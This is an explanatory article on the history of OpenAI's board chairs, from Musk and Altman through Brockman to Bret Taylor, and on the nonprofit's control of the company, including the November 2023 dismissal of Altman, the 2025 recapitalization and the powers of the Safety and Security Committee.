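# Who has chaired the OpenAI board: Musk, Altman, Brockman and Taylor

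## Who has chaired the OpenAI board, and what the office involves

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that develops ChatGPT. Four people have chaired the nonprofit's board since December 2015: Elon Musk, the head of Tesla; Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, a co-founder who came from the payments firm Stripe; and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Musk and Altman held the post jointly.

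Taylor is the current chair. The nonprofit has called itself the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. When it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a director, it quoted Taylor as chair of both its own board and the company's. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) appeared on 9 September.

The evidence for the earlier chairs is more scattered. OpenAI named its co-chairs in a launch announcement that Conn reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (2015). OpenAI (2019) called Brockman chairman in a post about its new for-profit arm. The departure dates come from tax returns, which the news organization ProPublica collects under the heading *Openai Inc*, and from Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Loeber compiled the timeline from filings and archived web pages the day after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. *This is the new OpenAI board*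 (TechCentral, 2023) reports that Altman returned within days under an agreement that also made Taylor chair.

| Chair | Title used | Start | End | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Co-chair | 11 December 2015, at the launch | 21 February 2018, resigned from the board | Launch announcement in Conn; 2018 tax return in ProPublica |
| Sam Altman | Co-chair | 11 December 2015, at the launch | Date unknown; Brockman had the title by 11 March 2019 | Launch announcement in Conn; OpenAI's 2019 post |
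| Greg Brockman | Chairman | Date unknown; in office by 11 March 2019 | 17 November 2023, removed by fellow directors | OpenAI's 2019 post; Loeber |
| Bret Taylor | Chair | November 2023, under the agreement for Altman's return | Still in office in September 2026 | TechCentral; OpenAI Foundation |

### The board and the company beneath it

A nonprofit has no shareholders. The certificate of incorporation attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, rules out both capital stock and private gain. The directors hold authority as a group and owe their duties to the organization's stated purpose. A chief executive runs the organization day to day and answers to the board, which can dismiss him. A chair leads the board, usually decides when and where it meets (Fortune, 2023), and often speaks for it in public.

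Directors can also be executives, and at OpenAI some have been. In March 2019 Brockman was chairman and chief technology officer, while Altman was chief executive and a fellow director. Brockman therefore led the board that supervised Altman, and presumably reported to Altman as chief technology officer.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to help pay for its research. In October 2025, a recapitalization (a restructuring of the company's ownership) replaced that subsidiary with OpenAI Group PBC. The new company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time.

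Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board, which picks the company's directors, and the company's board. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Christiano is one of the exceptions and attends as a non-voting observer.

### What the bylaws gave the chair

The bylaws in the 2017 filing gave the first co-chairs, Musk and Altman, no more power than any other director. They took effect on 4 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI announced the two as co-chairs. Article VI lists the officers as a president, a secretary and a treasurer, plus any others the board chooses to appoint, but it does not mention a chair of the board. The only chair mentioned in the eleven pages is the chair of an audit committee, in a clause about who may not also sit on the finance committee.

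OpenAI's rules gave the president the work a chair would normally do. Under Article VI, the president is the chief executive and presides at every board meeting. Under Article IV, the president or any two directors can call a meeting with forty-eight hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. In August 2017, OpenAI listed its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as president. If the board followed its rules, Clark ran the meetings, and Musk and Altman attended as ordinary directors.

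The voting rules gave Musk and Altman no advantage over other directors. Each director had one vote, and nobody had an extra vote to break a tie. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present decided. Musk and Altman could jointly call a meeting, but so could any other two directors.

The chair also had no job security. Many nonprofits have a wider membership that elects the board, but OpenAI's directors were its only members, and the members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause. Article II let them do this by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. The number of signatures required was the number of votes needed at a full meeting, which was four on a board of six.

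(The certificate of incorporation, which is a month older than the bylaws, provides that the corporation has no members at all. It makes little practical difference here, since on either reading nobody outside the board had a vote.)

The board had six members in November 2023, when four of them dismissed Altman and removed Brockman, the chair. Fortune reported Brockman's account that he did not know beforehand about the meeting to fire Altman. The 2016 bylaws may not still have been in force by then, but if they were, the chairmanship gave him no way to block his own removal.

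Later bylaws may have defined the office more formally, but no version that does so seems to be public. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), which set conditions for the recapitalization, does not mention the chair of the board, though its 28 points cover the duties of the nonprofit's directors, their power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company decisions that need the nonprofit's written approval.

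The memorandum defines the role of the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, the group of Foundation directors that oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. The chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that its directors regularly receive. His committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum gives Taylor no comparable powers as board chair. It assigns even the twice-yearly meetings with the attorney general's staff to members of a separate committee on mission and strategy.

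According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a rule from the same month requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This account comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, so it comes from one side of a dispute. Taylor is one of the directors whose votes would count, but the rule as reported gives the chair's vote no extra weight.

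Taylor's visible work as chair is speaking for the board. He put his name to the announcement of the recapitalization, *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), and to an *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) about how it was starting to use its resources. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation quoted him, as chair of both boards, welcoming two new directors from the financial industry. A chair can also have considerable influence over colleagues without any bylaw granting it, and public documents are a poor guide to that influence.

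### Titles in the tax returns

Larger US nonprofits file a Form 990 each year, a tax return that lists their directors with titles and pay. ProPublica's extracts of OpenAI's returns list nobody as chair until 2023.

| Year | Musk | Altman | Brockman | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Director | Director | CTO | |
| 2017 | Director | Director | Director/CTO | |
| 2018 | Director, with a note of his resignation | Director/President | Director/CTO | |
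| 2019–2020 | | Director/President | Director/CTO | |
| 2021 | | Director/President/CEO | Director/CTO | |
| 2022 | | Director/President/CEO | Director | |
| 2023 | | Director/President/CEO | Director | Director/Chair |
| 2024 | | Director/President/CEO | Director/President (former) | Director |

A missing title on a Form 990 is weak evidence that somebody was not chair, so the returns don't establish that Musk, Altman and Brockman never held the post. The 2024 return goes back to listing Taylor only as "Director", although OpenAI called him chair both before and after that year. Whoever fills in the form seems to record the offices that the bylaws recognize, such as president and treasurer, and to have added "chair" just once.

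OpenAI has also kept to the old titles even in its countersuit against Musk. In a pleading from April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described him as a former co-chair of the board and, in line with the bylaws, a "member" of the nonprofit. Musk's own complaint also uses the title "co-chairman", making this one of the few points in the case on which the two sides agree.

The size of the first board is less clear. In a November 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, Altman planned to start with three directors (himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever) and have two outsiders elected later. Loeber counts only Musk and Altman as directors at the launch, based on an interview Altman gave at the time. For the end of 2016 he lists four names, with a question mark next to one, Jonathan Levy.

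The filings suggest that the count of four includes an officer who wasn't a director. The 2017 registration form lists Levy as secretary and treasurer, and Clark, Musk and Altman as directors. The 2016 tax return shows the same split. The form isn't fully reliable, since it omits Holden Karnofsky, the founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who by Loeber's dating had joined five months earlier. Still, the likeliest sequence is two directors at the launch and three by the end of 2016. If the first board did have only two members, both were co-chairs, so the title didn't distinguish one from the other.

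### Who was chair in 2018

Musk resigned on 21 February 2018, according to the tax return for that year. Loeber dates his exit a day earlier and calls it a removal, but OpenAI also said in its pleading that he resigned that month, after the other founders refused to give him control. "Resigned" is the safer word, because OpenAI was suing Musk when it wrote the pleading and had little reason to soften its account.

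The sources then name no chairman for more than a year. The earliest document that calls Brockman chairman appears to be OpenAI's post of 11 March 2019, which lists him first among the directors as "Chairman & CTO" and Altman only as chief executive. Fortune (2019) used the same title for Brockman in July. Neither source gives the date he took over.

No document found so far establishes who chaired the board immediately after Musk left. Altman may have continued as sole chair, though no document found describes him that way. Brockman may have taken over at once, or the post may have lapsed until OpenAI set up its for-profit arm and needed to present a board to investors. Loeber's timeline marks nobody as chair between Musk's departure and Brockman's removal in 2023.

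One indirect clue is that Altman's title on the tax return changes in 2018 from director to director and president, and under the 2016 bylaws the president presided at board meetings. If those bylaws still applied, Altman ran the meetings for at least part of that year, whether or not he was still a chair. He would also have run them after March 2019, because he was still president of the nonprofit, even though Brockman had the title of chairman by then.

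## The founders as chairs: Musk, Altman and Brockman, 2015 to 2023

The founders argued, mostly by email, about who would control the technology once it worked, and much of that correspondence is now public. They don't seem to have argued about the title of co-chair, which carried little power.

Some of the messages came out as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI released others in December 2024, in a post meant to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Neither collection is neutral, but where both include the same message, the texts match almost word for word, so the main risk is that messages were selectively left out.

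| Date | Message | Released through |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May and 24 June 2015 | Altman proposes a lab, and a way to govern it, to Musk | Lawsuit |
| 20 November 2015 | Musk suggests an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit | OpenAI's post |
| 8 December 2015 | Musk and Altman draft the launch statement | Lawsuit |
| 22 February and 27 April 2016 | Musk on DeepMind and on concentrated power | Lawsuit |
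| 28 August 2017 | Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, reports the other founders' conditions | Lawsuit |
| 13 September 2017 | Musk's plan for the board of a for-profit | OpenAI's post |
| 20 September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever object; Musk ends the talks | Both |
| 22 September 2017 | Zilis reports that the others will stay with the nonprofit | Lawsuit |
| 31 January 2018 | Musk predicts that OpenAI will fail | Both |
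| 31 January 2018 | Brockman replies on safety and the nonprofit | OpenAI's post |
| 25 March 2018 | Zilis reminds Musk to resign formally | Lawsuit |

### Musk and control of the company

Musk said he feared a single owner of AI. At OpenAI's launch he proposed to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" so that no person or small group would hold the power alone, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. He privately identified the owner he feared as DeepMind, Google's AI lab, writing to Brockman in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he told an aide that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI.

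Musk was less attached to the nonprofit form. In November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure didn't "seem optimal" and that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI presents this email as early evidence that he questioned the nonprofit, and it is, but his stated worry was about pay. Staff would have received a nonprofit salary plus stock in Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman ran, and Musk thought the mixture would confuse their incentives.

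By the summer of 2017 the other founders had doubts about the nonprofit too. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people) would cost up to $10 billion, far more than donors were likely to give. Brockman then sent Musk a three-step plan: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and eventually a government project, whose date he left as question marks. All of them were now considering a for-profit, but they had not yet settled who would run it.

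According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. In an email of 13 September, he proposed that he have the right to appoint four directors, with three seats for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to perhaps sixteen members, and his four seats would then carry 25% of the votes, the smallest share he was comfortable with.

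The email also contained a rule that made this dilution uncertain. Nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore block a newcomer, and Musk would have appointed four. His share of the votes would have fallen from 57% to 25% only if his own appointees let it. (Any two of the other three founders would have had the same veto, so they could have kept his allies out, but they couldn't have outvoted him.)

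Brockman and Sutskever did not mention that rule when they objected a week later, but they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he currently intended, and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk replied within nine minutes that "discussions are over". He said they should either leave or continue with the nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

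The court exhibits support OpenAI's account that control was the sticking point. Zilis had told Musk in August that the pair's one non-negotiable condition was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and suggested they go and start a company.

The exhibits also contain evidence that is less convenient for OpenAI and missing from its own selection. Two days after the talks collapsed, Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to give a guarantee. She wrote that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". OpenAI announced its for-profit arm eighteen months later.

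### Why Musk left

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he endorsed a proposal from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founding member who had moved to Tesla, to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for its research with car sales. According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work for Tesla. Musk said goodbye to them on 20 February.

OpenAI gave the public a different reason for Musk's departure. According to O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, the company said it would remove a "potential future conflict for Elon", because Tesla was developing self-driving systems. That was probably true, since Musk told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which would have made it hard for him to stay on OpenAI's board. But the explanation left out the failed negotiations. The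 fullest account of his bid for control comes from OpenAI, his opponent in court, but his own emails show that he asked for initial control and later favored joining OpenAI to Tesla.

On 25 March Zilis told Musk that he was "still technically on the board" and should send Altman a one-line resignation, effective 20 February. This may be why the sources disagree about the day he left.

### Altman, from co-chair to chief executive

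Altman first emailed Musk about the project in May 2015. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. In June he proposed a governing group of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide cases where it was unclear what that meant. He added that whoever they hired to run the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk answered, "Agree on all".

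That last condition did not survive. By March 2019 Altman was both chief executive and a director.

In 2015, Altman argued publicly for many AIs instead of one. *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit to stop AI* (2015) reports that he compared a rogue AI to Dr. Evil, the film villain. People are safe from such a man because most other people are not like him, and Altman thought that many AIs in many hands would likewise hold a rogue one in check. The argument depends on the AIs being roughly equal in strength, a condition Brockman stated explicitly in a March 2016 note to Musk, adding that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

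Three days before the launch, Musk drafted a sentence about keeping the power of digital intelligence from becoming "overly concentrated". An hour later, Altman rewrote it to say that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". OpenAI (2015) published a milder statement, which dropped the warning about concentration and said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI also promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage its researchers to publish.

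The founders saw that openness as temporary. In January 2016 someone outside OpenAI warned Musk that publishing everything could make AI more dangerous. Sutskever told the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in the name meant sharing the benefits, not necessarily the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI later published less, but this is weak evidence that Altman changed his mind about openness, because his colleagues had planned for it within a month of the launch.

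Altman changed his position on shareholders. *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, written by critics of OpenAI's restructuring plans, quotes him as saying in 2017, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." By March 2018, a month after Musk left, Zilis was reporting that Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in. The for-profit arm that OpenAI announced a year later capped returns for its first investors at 100 times.

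Altman defended the change in a text message to Musk in October 2022. He wrote that he had seen no alternative, given how much capital OpenAI needed, and that the board could still cancel all equity if safety required it. In 2017 he had relied on OpenAI having no shareholders, but he now relied on the power of the board, chaired by Brockman, to overrule them.

### Brockman in the chair

Brockman made his fullest known statement on safety before he became chair. In his reply to Musk on 31 January 2018, he wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI had to try to remain a nonprofit, with a duty to humanity, and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had complained of at other institutions. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race.

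He also told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That period ended in early 2021, and safety is still unsolved.

Few public statements by Brockman as chairman have turned up. The closest thing to an agenda for his board is OpenAI's March 2019 post, which announced the for-profit arm and described the nonprofit's authority over it. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which had to put OpenAI's charter ahead of its investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and any who did, including a chairman, could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

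*Not For Private Gain* also quotes Brockman as saying that the "true mission" was for AGI to go well for humanity, and that OpenAI did not have to be the one to build it. He may or may not have been chair when he said this. Read literally, the remark gives a board grounds to stop its own company's research, since the mission would still be fulfilled if someone else succeeded.

There is a reasonable case for having an executive chair the board, though Brockman doesn't seem to have defended the arrangement in public. Outside directors have other jobs and depend on management for information. A chairman who works at the company can see problems early and explain technical risks to the others. In 2019 outsiders also held five of the eight seats, so an executive chairman could not outvote them.

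The case against Brockman as chair is that he worked for Altman while leading the board that supervised Altman. The September 2017 email gave a reason to worry about this. In it, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that Altman had been a real counterbalance to him, and that they were "much worse" at it. They admitted that they had been ready to ignore who would control AGI in the long run, partly because they were thinking about their own equity. They were writing about standing up to Musk, and Brockman may have found Altman easier to oppose. But independence from a strong-willed colleague is a large part of what a board needs from its chair.

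By November 2023 the outsiders had lost their majority, and the board had three employees and three outside members. The employees were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, of a research center at Georgetown University.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Brockman. Sutskever told him he was fired. Soon after, by Brockman's account in O'Brien, Sutskever told Brockman on a separate call that he was off the board.

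In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which hindered its ability to do its job. The directors gave no example, and the company declined to answer questions. The directors did not accuse Brockman of anything. They announced that he would be "stepping down as chairman" but would keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive. This was a gentle description of his removal, which four colleagues had decided without him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

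Brockman resigned from the company the same day. His message to staff included the line "based on today's news, i quit".

Brockman's position as chair could not have saved him or Altman. If the 2016 rules still applied, four of the six votes were enough to remove them, and the chair had no veto. An extra vote to break ties would not have helped either, because the two men had only two votes against four.

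Four was also the minimum needed to remove Altman, so the three outsiders needed the signature of one of the executives. Sutskever gave his, helping to dismiss his own boss. In its announcement, the board described itself as mostly independent. That was correct by that evening, when outsiders held three of the four remaining seats, but not that morning, when they held three of six.

The board's complaint is also relevant to the case for an executive chairman. The directors believed that Altman was not giving them accurate information, and Brockman was the one person in a position to correct this. He either didn't notice what concerned them or didn't consider it a problem. That evening he wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", which suggests that he was on Altman's side.

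The decision lasted five days. On Sunday 19 November the board passed over Altman again and chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered Altman and Brockman a new research team. On Monday, 745 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever signed the letter too. The three outsiders could still outvote him three to one, but they would have had little left to control if the staff quit, and by 22 November they had agreed to bring Altman back.

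Altman and Brockman returned to the company without board seats, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Under the agreement, Taylor, who had never worked at OpenAI, became chair.

### The founders in 2026

Altman and Brockman run OpenAI, while Musk now competes with it through xAI, the AI company he started in March 2023. Musk took his complaints about OpenAI's structure to trial in 2026.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, no longer chairs the board but runs more of the company than he did as chairman. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman told the New York Times in an interview on 18 November that Brockman had moved from writing code in the early years to managing the company. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* describes Brockman as the public face of the September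 launch of Astra, OpenAI's new model.

Altman still warns about concentrated power, but his remedy has changed. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer in August he was worried a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) had already presented a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that the principles leave out a range of competing providers. Altman was offering everyone access to AGI, which OpenAI could supply while remaining one of the few companies that make it. In 2015 he had wanted many AIs in many hands so that they could check each other, a protection that a billion people using the same company's model would not have.

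The criticism fits Altman and Brockman's joint statement of 30 November less well. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, but its main concern is whether people will control AGI at all, rather than which person might, as in the 2017 emails. Altman had told Axios (2026) in September that "people should run the future, not AI."

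The two men propose that all the leading labs accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they point to OpenAI's pause in training in September as a sign that they mean it.

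Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs, or what would happen to a lab that ignored the rules. One reason may be that they don't fully agree. Twelve days earlier, Altman had said that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but disagreed about the risks and how to prevent it.

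In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because a lab that had to prove its safeguards before each step would face a real constraint. But nobody has yet set a threshold at which OpenAI or anyone else must stop, so the criticism is fair for now.

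## Bret Taylor's chairmanship and his case for it, since November 2023

Taylor was the first chair of OpenAI's board who had neither helped found OpenAI nor worked there. He doesn't seem to have published a general argument for outside chairs, so the case for one has to come from his statements at each step and the board's actions under him.

### Why Taylor

Altman and Taylor announced the new board to staff in late November 2023 without explaining why Taylor would lead it. His record is a likely reason. He had co-created Google Maps, helped run Salesforce and chaired Twitter's board when Musk tried to buy the company in 2022.

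Meyer (2025) describes that fight in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*. Days after Twitter announced that Musk would join its board, he said he would bid for the whole company instead. He offered $44 billion, then tried to back out. Taylor's board sued him, and Musk completed the purchase in October. Taylor dealt with Musk directly during the lawsuit and kept his own public statements few and calm. The head of another company where Taylor had been a director said he was the one who would "take the emotion out of this", which nobody had done during the five days OpenAI had just been through.

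In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Taylor said he accepted because he had been "pretty anxious" that weekend that OpenAI's mission was at risk.

The new board started with Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. In his first message to staff, Taylor promised to recruit directors with experience "from technology to safety to policy", to have a committee oversee a review of the recent events, and to improve OpenAI's governance. Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. The aim was for users, customers, employees, partners and community members to "trust that OpenAI will continue to thrive".

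Taylor's case for his chairmanship is mainly a promise of stability. The previous directors had worried that they couldn't trust the chief executive, while his reasoning started from the staff revolt that had defeated them. On this view, safety oversight requires a chair whom employees and investors trust, even if he is no expert on safety.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board created the committee on 28 May 2024, less than ten days after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left that month. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products", as Morris (2024) reports in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

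The first version of the committee was weak. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the head of security, so employees held six of the nine places, counting Altman. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

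(It isn't clear who led it. Morris says Altman did. OpenAI put the word "Chair" after Taylor's name, but that may refer only to his position on the board.)

The committee changed within four months. Kolter, who studies AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee on 8 August (OpenAI, 2024) and became the committee's chair on 16 September. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. OpenAI listed these four in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) without saying who had left, but Taylor, Altman and the five employees are not on the list. Engadget reported Altman's departure in *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

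According to Fortune (2024), the committee also went from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and having the power to delay launches. OpenAI described this authority slightly more narrowly, saying the committee would exercise it "along with the full board".

The memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General dates the committee's authority to a unanimous written consent of 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement. Taylor and Altman were both directors, so both must have agreed.

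This is probably the best early evidence for Taylor's model. He and Altman gave up their seats on the committee, and a specialist from outside the company took charge. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements about the committee quotes Taylor, so they don't give his reasons for leaving.

### The first restructuring plan and Musk's bid

The board's December 2024 proposal is much harder to defend as oversight. OpenAI (2024) said the board aimed to find the best structure for the mission, make the nonprofit sustainable and equip "each arm to do its part". The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain describes the remaining nonprofit as an entirely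 separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

Thirteen months after Taylor became chair, his board proposed giving up the authority that made it unusual. The rationale was that OpenAI needed ever more capital, and investors worried that a board with no duty to them might act against their interests, as the 2023 board had.

In February 2025, while this plan was still open, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) lists Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital and 8VC, the firm of investor Joe Lonsdale, among his backers. Musk said he wanted OpenAI to be open-source and focused on safety again. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped its conversion to a for-profit.

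The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. Taylor said OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the offer Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". He added that any reorganization would "strengthen our nonprofit and its mission". In its formal answer, the board relied on the directors' duty rather than Musk's motives. Spectrum News 13 (2025) quotes a letter in which an OpenAI attorney wrote that the proposal was "not in the best interests" of the mission.

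Governance experts generally thought the board was entitled to refuse Musk's offer. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors told Meyer that directors would need a reason unrelated to money before handing a nonprofit to someone with different goals. Law professor Jill Horwitz pointed out that Musk could buy only the nonprofit's assets, not the nonprofit itself, and so was unlikely to gain control of its board.

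Taylor's experience at Twitter, where his board made Musk pay shareholders the price he had agreed to, was useful here. But OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so even a very high price was not in itself a reason to sell.

Taylor's claim that any reorganization would strengthen the nonprofit was less convincing. The December plan would have given the nonprofit money but taken away its control of the company, which would have strengthened it only if money mattered more than control.

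Musk's bid may have helped the nonprofit get more for its assets. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Bloomberg that the board could reject the offer but couldn't ignore what it implied about the value of those assets. Eight months later the nonprofit received shares worth about a third more than Musk had offered, although shares in a private company are harder to spend than cash.

### Why the nonprofit kept control

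On 5 May 2025 the board dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it and own a large share. In a signed note published by OpenAI (2025), Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and having "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

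The attorneys general of Delaware and California deserve much of the credit for OpenAI's change of plan. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. The Delaware Department of Justice said OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

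Taylor's board first proposed removing the most protective part of today's structure, which weakens the view that an experienced outside chair protected the mission. The fairer defense is that his board listened, changed course in public and reached a settlement. Taylor later acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of the discussions, and he said the changes had made OpenAI better.

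The new plan also had a drawback. Altman's letter in the same announcement said OpenAI would drop the cap on investors' returns and give everyone ordinary stock. Without the cap, investors would share in all of the gain if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable.

In his *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, published on 11 September 2025, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit's stake under the deal would exceed $100 billion. He also wrote that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission", and the attorneys general then made that promise a condition.

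California and OpenAI signed the memorandum on 27 October, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions and would not oppose the plan in court. Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", but did not compare it with governance at any other company.

### How the Foundation controls the company

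The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, called Class N, and on the committee's authority over safety. The memorandum sets out who can do what:

| Decision | Who makes it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation's board alone | Lasts as long as the Foundation holds Class N shares |
| Removing the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Same condition, but the memorandum does not call this power exclusive |
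| Halting a model's release | The Safety and Security Committee | Applies even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release |
| Changing the company's mission or selling its main assets | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of mission or control |
| Giving up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board | No specific test, though a change of control requires the same notice |

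These powers don't depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. At closing it held 26%, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI is now probably smaller as a percentage but larger in dollars. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, existing owners kept about 86% of the company, and the Foundation's 26% fell to 22.3%. Not For Private Gain (2026) uses this calculation to value the stake at about $190 billion.

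Taylor defends the arrangement by arguing that the company's success gives the Foundation more money to spend on its mission. The arrangement also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want the company to grow, even though a safety committee sometimes has to slow a company down. The memorandum addresses this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's.

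To let the committee enforce this, the memorandum requires a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far the right extends. The committee's authority is also harder to weaken than it was in 2024, because the Foundation must tell California's attorney general before making any material change to it.

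There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases too, and that nobody had pushed back. He gave no public account of which models or risks were involved.

Other conditions support this arrangement:

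- A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies.
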